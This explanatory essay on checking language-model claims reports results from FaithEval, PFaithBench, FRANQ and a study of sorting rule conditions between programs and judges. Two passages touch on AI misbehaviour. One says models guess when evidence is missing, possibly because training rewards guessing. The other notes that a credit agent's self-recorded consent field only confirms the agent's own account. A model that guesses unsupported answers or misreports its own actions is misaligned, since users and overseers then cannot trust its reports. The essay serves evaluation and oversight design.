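*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of such conflicts, treats repeating the source as correct. It contains about 4,900 questions with passages of three kinds, and models are told to answer using only the passage.

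| Passage | Questions | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence for the answer is missing | 2,400 | "unknown" |
| Two documents support different answers | 1,500 | "conflict" |
| An invented text contradicts accepted facts | 1,000 | The false answer in the text |

The last group is based on school science questions. One question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage describes the magnetic properties of wood. A model that chooses "wood is buoyant" fails.

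GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these science questions correctly without any passage. With the false passages, it gave the expected answer 47.5% of the time, whereas people reached 95% on a sample. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists other models' scores and notes that more powerful models often did worse, perhaps because they rely more on memory. GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.2%, while the small Mistral 7B scored 73.8%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored 73.9%, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

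GPT-4o's "failures" would be the better answers for a student, but departing from the passage in the same way would be a serious fault for a company that has just changed its refund policy. A response passes if it mentions the expected answer, so the scoring also can't distinguish a model that repeats the false claim from one that attributes the claim to the passage and adds that it is wrong.

Telling models to watch for conflicts can also make them less accurate when there are none. When Ming and colleagues added the "conflict" instruction to questions with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The false passages are also fairly easy to recognize. In tests by Luo and colleagues, newer models resisted them more than they resisted any other kind of false document.

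### When the evidence is missing

A model can do well on a test by always answering if every passage contains the answer, or by always declining if none does. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, therefore ask each question twice, with two passages that differ only in the key evidence. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The first passage dates the start of compulsory education there to 1852, and the second leaves out the state and the year.

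The instructions tell the model to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if the passage is insufficient. To pass a pair, the model must answer correctly with the evidence and abstain without it. A model that always answers would score zero, as would one that always abstains. The table gives percentages averaged over four groups of questions.

| Model | Correct with evidence | Answered without evidence | Passed the pair |
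|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 78.4 | 17.3 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.5 | 23.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 78.5 | 27.9 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8 | 32.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 81.4 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 37.9 | 12.2 | 32.4 |

Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning was the most accurate of the 39 models when it had the evidence, but it also answered more than half of the questions when it didn't. Olmo 3 7B declined to answer 48% of the questions even when it had the evidence. For 35 of the 39 models, answering too readily was the more common error. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training methods that reward correct answers and count "I don't know" as a mistake have led models to guess. The study covers only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial systems would do.

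If a model replies "1852" to the shortened passage, it is right about Massachusetts but still fails, because it didn't follow an instruction and gave an answer that the passage can't confirm. The test also shows how the model behaves when the passage doesn't contain the answer. A model that answers from memory will do so whether its memory is right or wrong, and the two replies may look alike.

The results suggest that answers given without evidence deserve little trust. Only 15 to 41% of them matched the reference answer, depending on the model family. This range somewhat understates the match rate for real facts, because about a quarter of the pairs use invented facts that no model could remember. Even if none of the matches came from those pairs, the rate for real facts would be only slightly above half in the best family. Some of the matches will also have been lucky guesses.

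For someone who simply wants to know the year, "1852" is still a better answer than "I don't know." The test suits systems whose users rely on every statement having support in the file.

Developers can train models toward either behavior. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of this kind, it passed 61% of multi-document pairs, up from 30%. The pairing was essential, because when sufficient passages came from one collection and insufficient ones from another, the model apparently learned to recognize the collection. It then answered 63% of the multi-document questions that lacked evidence and declined 62% of the single-document questions that had it.

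### Estimating truth from both sources of knowledge

A system that puts truth first still has a use for the grounding check. FRANQ, the method by Fadeeva and colleagues, uses its result to decide how to estimate whether a claim is true:

*P*(true) = *P*(grounded) × *P*(true | grounded) + *P*(ungrounded) × *P*(true | ungrounded)

The equation holds for any claim, because a claim is either grounded or not. The difficulty is in estimating the terms. These invented numbers show what the formula does with three claims about the museum:

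| Claim | *P*(grounded) | *P*(true), if grounded | *P*(true), if ungrounded | *P*(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult ticket costs 12 euros | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| There is a rooftop café | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| There is a cinema | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

For the café, the score is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.805. A grounding check alone would score both the café and the cinema at 0.05. FRANQ gives them different scores because the model seems to have information about the café but not about a cinema. But FRANQ gives the outdated ticket price the highest score of the three.

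Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the first term with AlignScore, which compares claims with chunks of a source. For long answers, they calculate the probability that the model assigned to the claim's words twice, with the retrieved passages in the prompt for use on grounded claims and without them for use on ungrounded ones. For short answers, they have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers vary.

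The method converts these raw scores into probabilities of being true by calibrating them on claims with known labels. If 85% of the labeled claims with a raw score around 0.6 were true, a new claim with that score is assigned a probability of 0.85. The main version of FRANQ calibrates grounded and ungrounded claims separately, since the same raw score can correspond to a different share of true claims in each group.

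To test the method on long answers, the researchers collected answers to 76 questions and labeled each claim for truth and grounding. A language model with web search assigned the first labels, and people reviewed the claims it had marked false or unverifiable. For short answers, the researchers used four existing sets of questions with answer keys. The scores below measure how well each method ranks false answers as more suspicious than true ones. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random guessing would get a score equal to the share of answers that are false.

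| Method, on short answers | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Falcon 3B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore alone | 0.415 | 0.432 | 0.666 | 0.376 |
| Best general measure of uncertainty | 0.629 | 0.640 | 0.702 | 0.467 |
| FRANQ | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.496 |

FRANQ is far better at finding false answers than a grounding check, which was never designed to find them. It is only slightly better than general measures of uncertainty, which ignore the difference between grounded and ungrounded claims. On the long answers, FRANQ's main version did better than every other method for two of the four models, but at least one simpler measure did better than it for the other two.

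The researchers also rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible false details. FRANQ then scored 0.813 and AlignScore 0.659. For this test, however, they changed FRANQ to estimate the truth of grounded claims from the model's probability without the passages, which scored 0.801 by itself. A developer would have to know that the documents were unreliable to make the same change.

### Who decides which check a claim needs

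So far a developer has chosen one check for a whole task, but an automated system that enforces hundreds of written rules may need a separate choice for each condition in each rule. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can decide if a condition should be checked by a fixed program or by a judge, who may be a person or a model. For example, if a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment.

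Four models, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, sorted 832 conditions into these two groups. Rhodes measured how well each pair of models agreed with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

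GPT-4o and Llama have the lowest kappa. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 conditions as suitable for a program, and Llama labelled 145. They agreed on 123 conditions, or 53%, because 39 were on both lists and 84 were on neither. At those rates, chance alone would produce 42% agreement, so kappa is (0.53 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.20.

Despite the low kappa, 39 of GPT-4o's 41 choices were also on Llama's list. Even if all 41 had been, kappa would have reached only 0.23. The two models seem to have similar ideas of which conditions are more mechanical, but to disagree about how mechanical a condition must be to qualify. Rhodes notes that most of the pairs come close to the highest kappa possible given their different rates. The difference still matters to a firm, because a program would decide 145 conditions if the firm used Llama and 41 if it used GPT-4o.

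Finding out which model is right requires reference labels, which a language model assigned for the regulatory text. By those labels, Llama sent 37% of the conditions that need judgment to a program, while GPT-4o sent 74% of the mechanical ones to a judge. These error rates are only as reliable as the labels, but kappa doesn't depend on the labels because it compares the models with one another. Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules. Agreement between the models was again low, from 0.34 to 0.48, but by the human labels all four erred on the side of caution.

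The errors were more dangerous on 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit. All four models leaned toward using a program for these conditions, and GPT-4o did so for 71% of those that need judgment. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has given it. The agent itself fills in the record's consent field, so a program that reads the field would only confirm the agent's own account, even though having the field makes the rule look mechanical.

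Neither agreement among the models nor more detailed instructions solved the problem. On the regulatory text, when all four models chose a program, they were right 97% of the time by the reference labels, but these unanimous choices covered only 21% of the conditions that a program could settle. On the agent's rules, their unanimous choices were right 83% of the time. More detailed instructions with worked examples brought the models to agreement on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disputed, but the new verdicts were right for only 58% of them, while choosing a program every time would have been right for 75%.

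Rhodes then tried accepting a condition only if a program written for it passed several tests, such as giving the same result when the record was reworded. On the agent's rules, this method accepted half as many conditions as requiring unanimous agreement did, and it was correct about as often, 85% of the time. The four models are now old. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later chose a program even more readily, but the study does not show how today's leading models would do.

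Most developers know what their system is for, so they can choose a check before the verdicts disagree. A museum, for example, can require a dated price list to support every answer about tickets, rather than rely on the model's judgment. The table lists a suitable check for some common tasks.

| Task | Check it needs | What a pass leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a document | Grounding in the document, plus a list of points the summary must contain | That the document is true |
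| Auditing accounts or a case file | Strict grounding with citations; the model reports gaps and conflicts | That the file is accurate and complete |
| Citing a court decision | A search of court records, then grounding in the text of the opinion | That the decision supports the lawyer's wider argument |
| Answering an open factual question | Truth, against a reference made independently of the answer | That the reference is right |
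| Quoting a current price | Truth, against a recent and dated record | That the price has not changed since |
| Applying a written rule to a person | Validity, plus a check of the facts about the person | That the formulas match the rule's wording |
| Proving a theorem | Validity, with a proof checker | That the formal statement is the intended theorem |
| Writing a program | Running it on test cases | How it behaves on other inputs |
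| Forecasting | Truth of the data and validity of any calculation | The forecast itself, until the date arrives |
| Deciding whether a disclosure is adequate | A qualified person's judgment, with the supporting facts checked separately | That another qualified person would agree |
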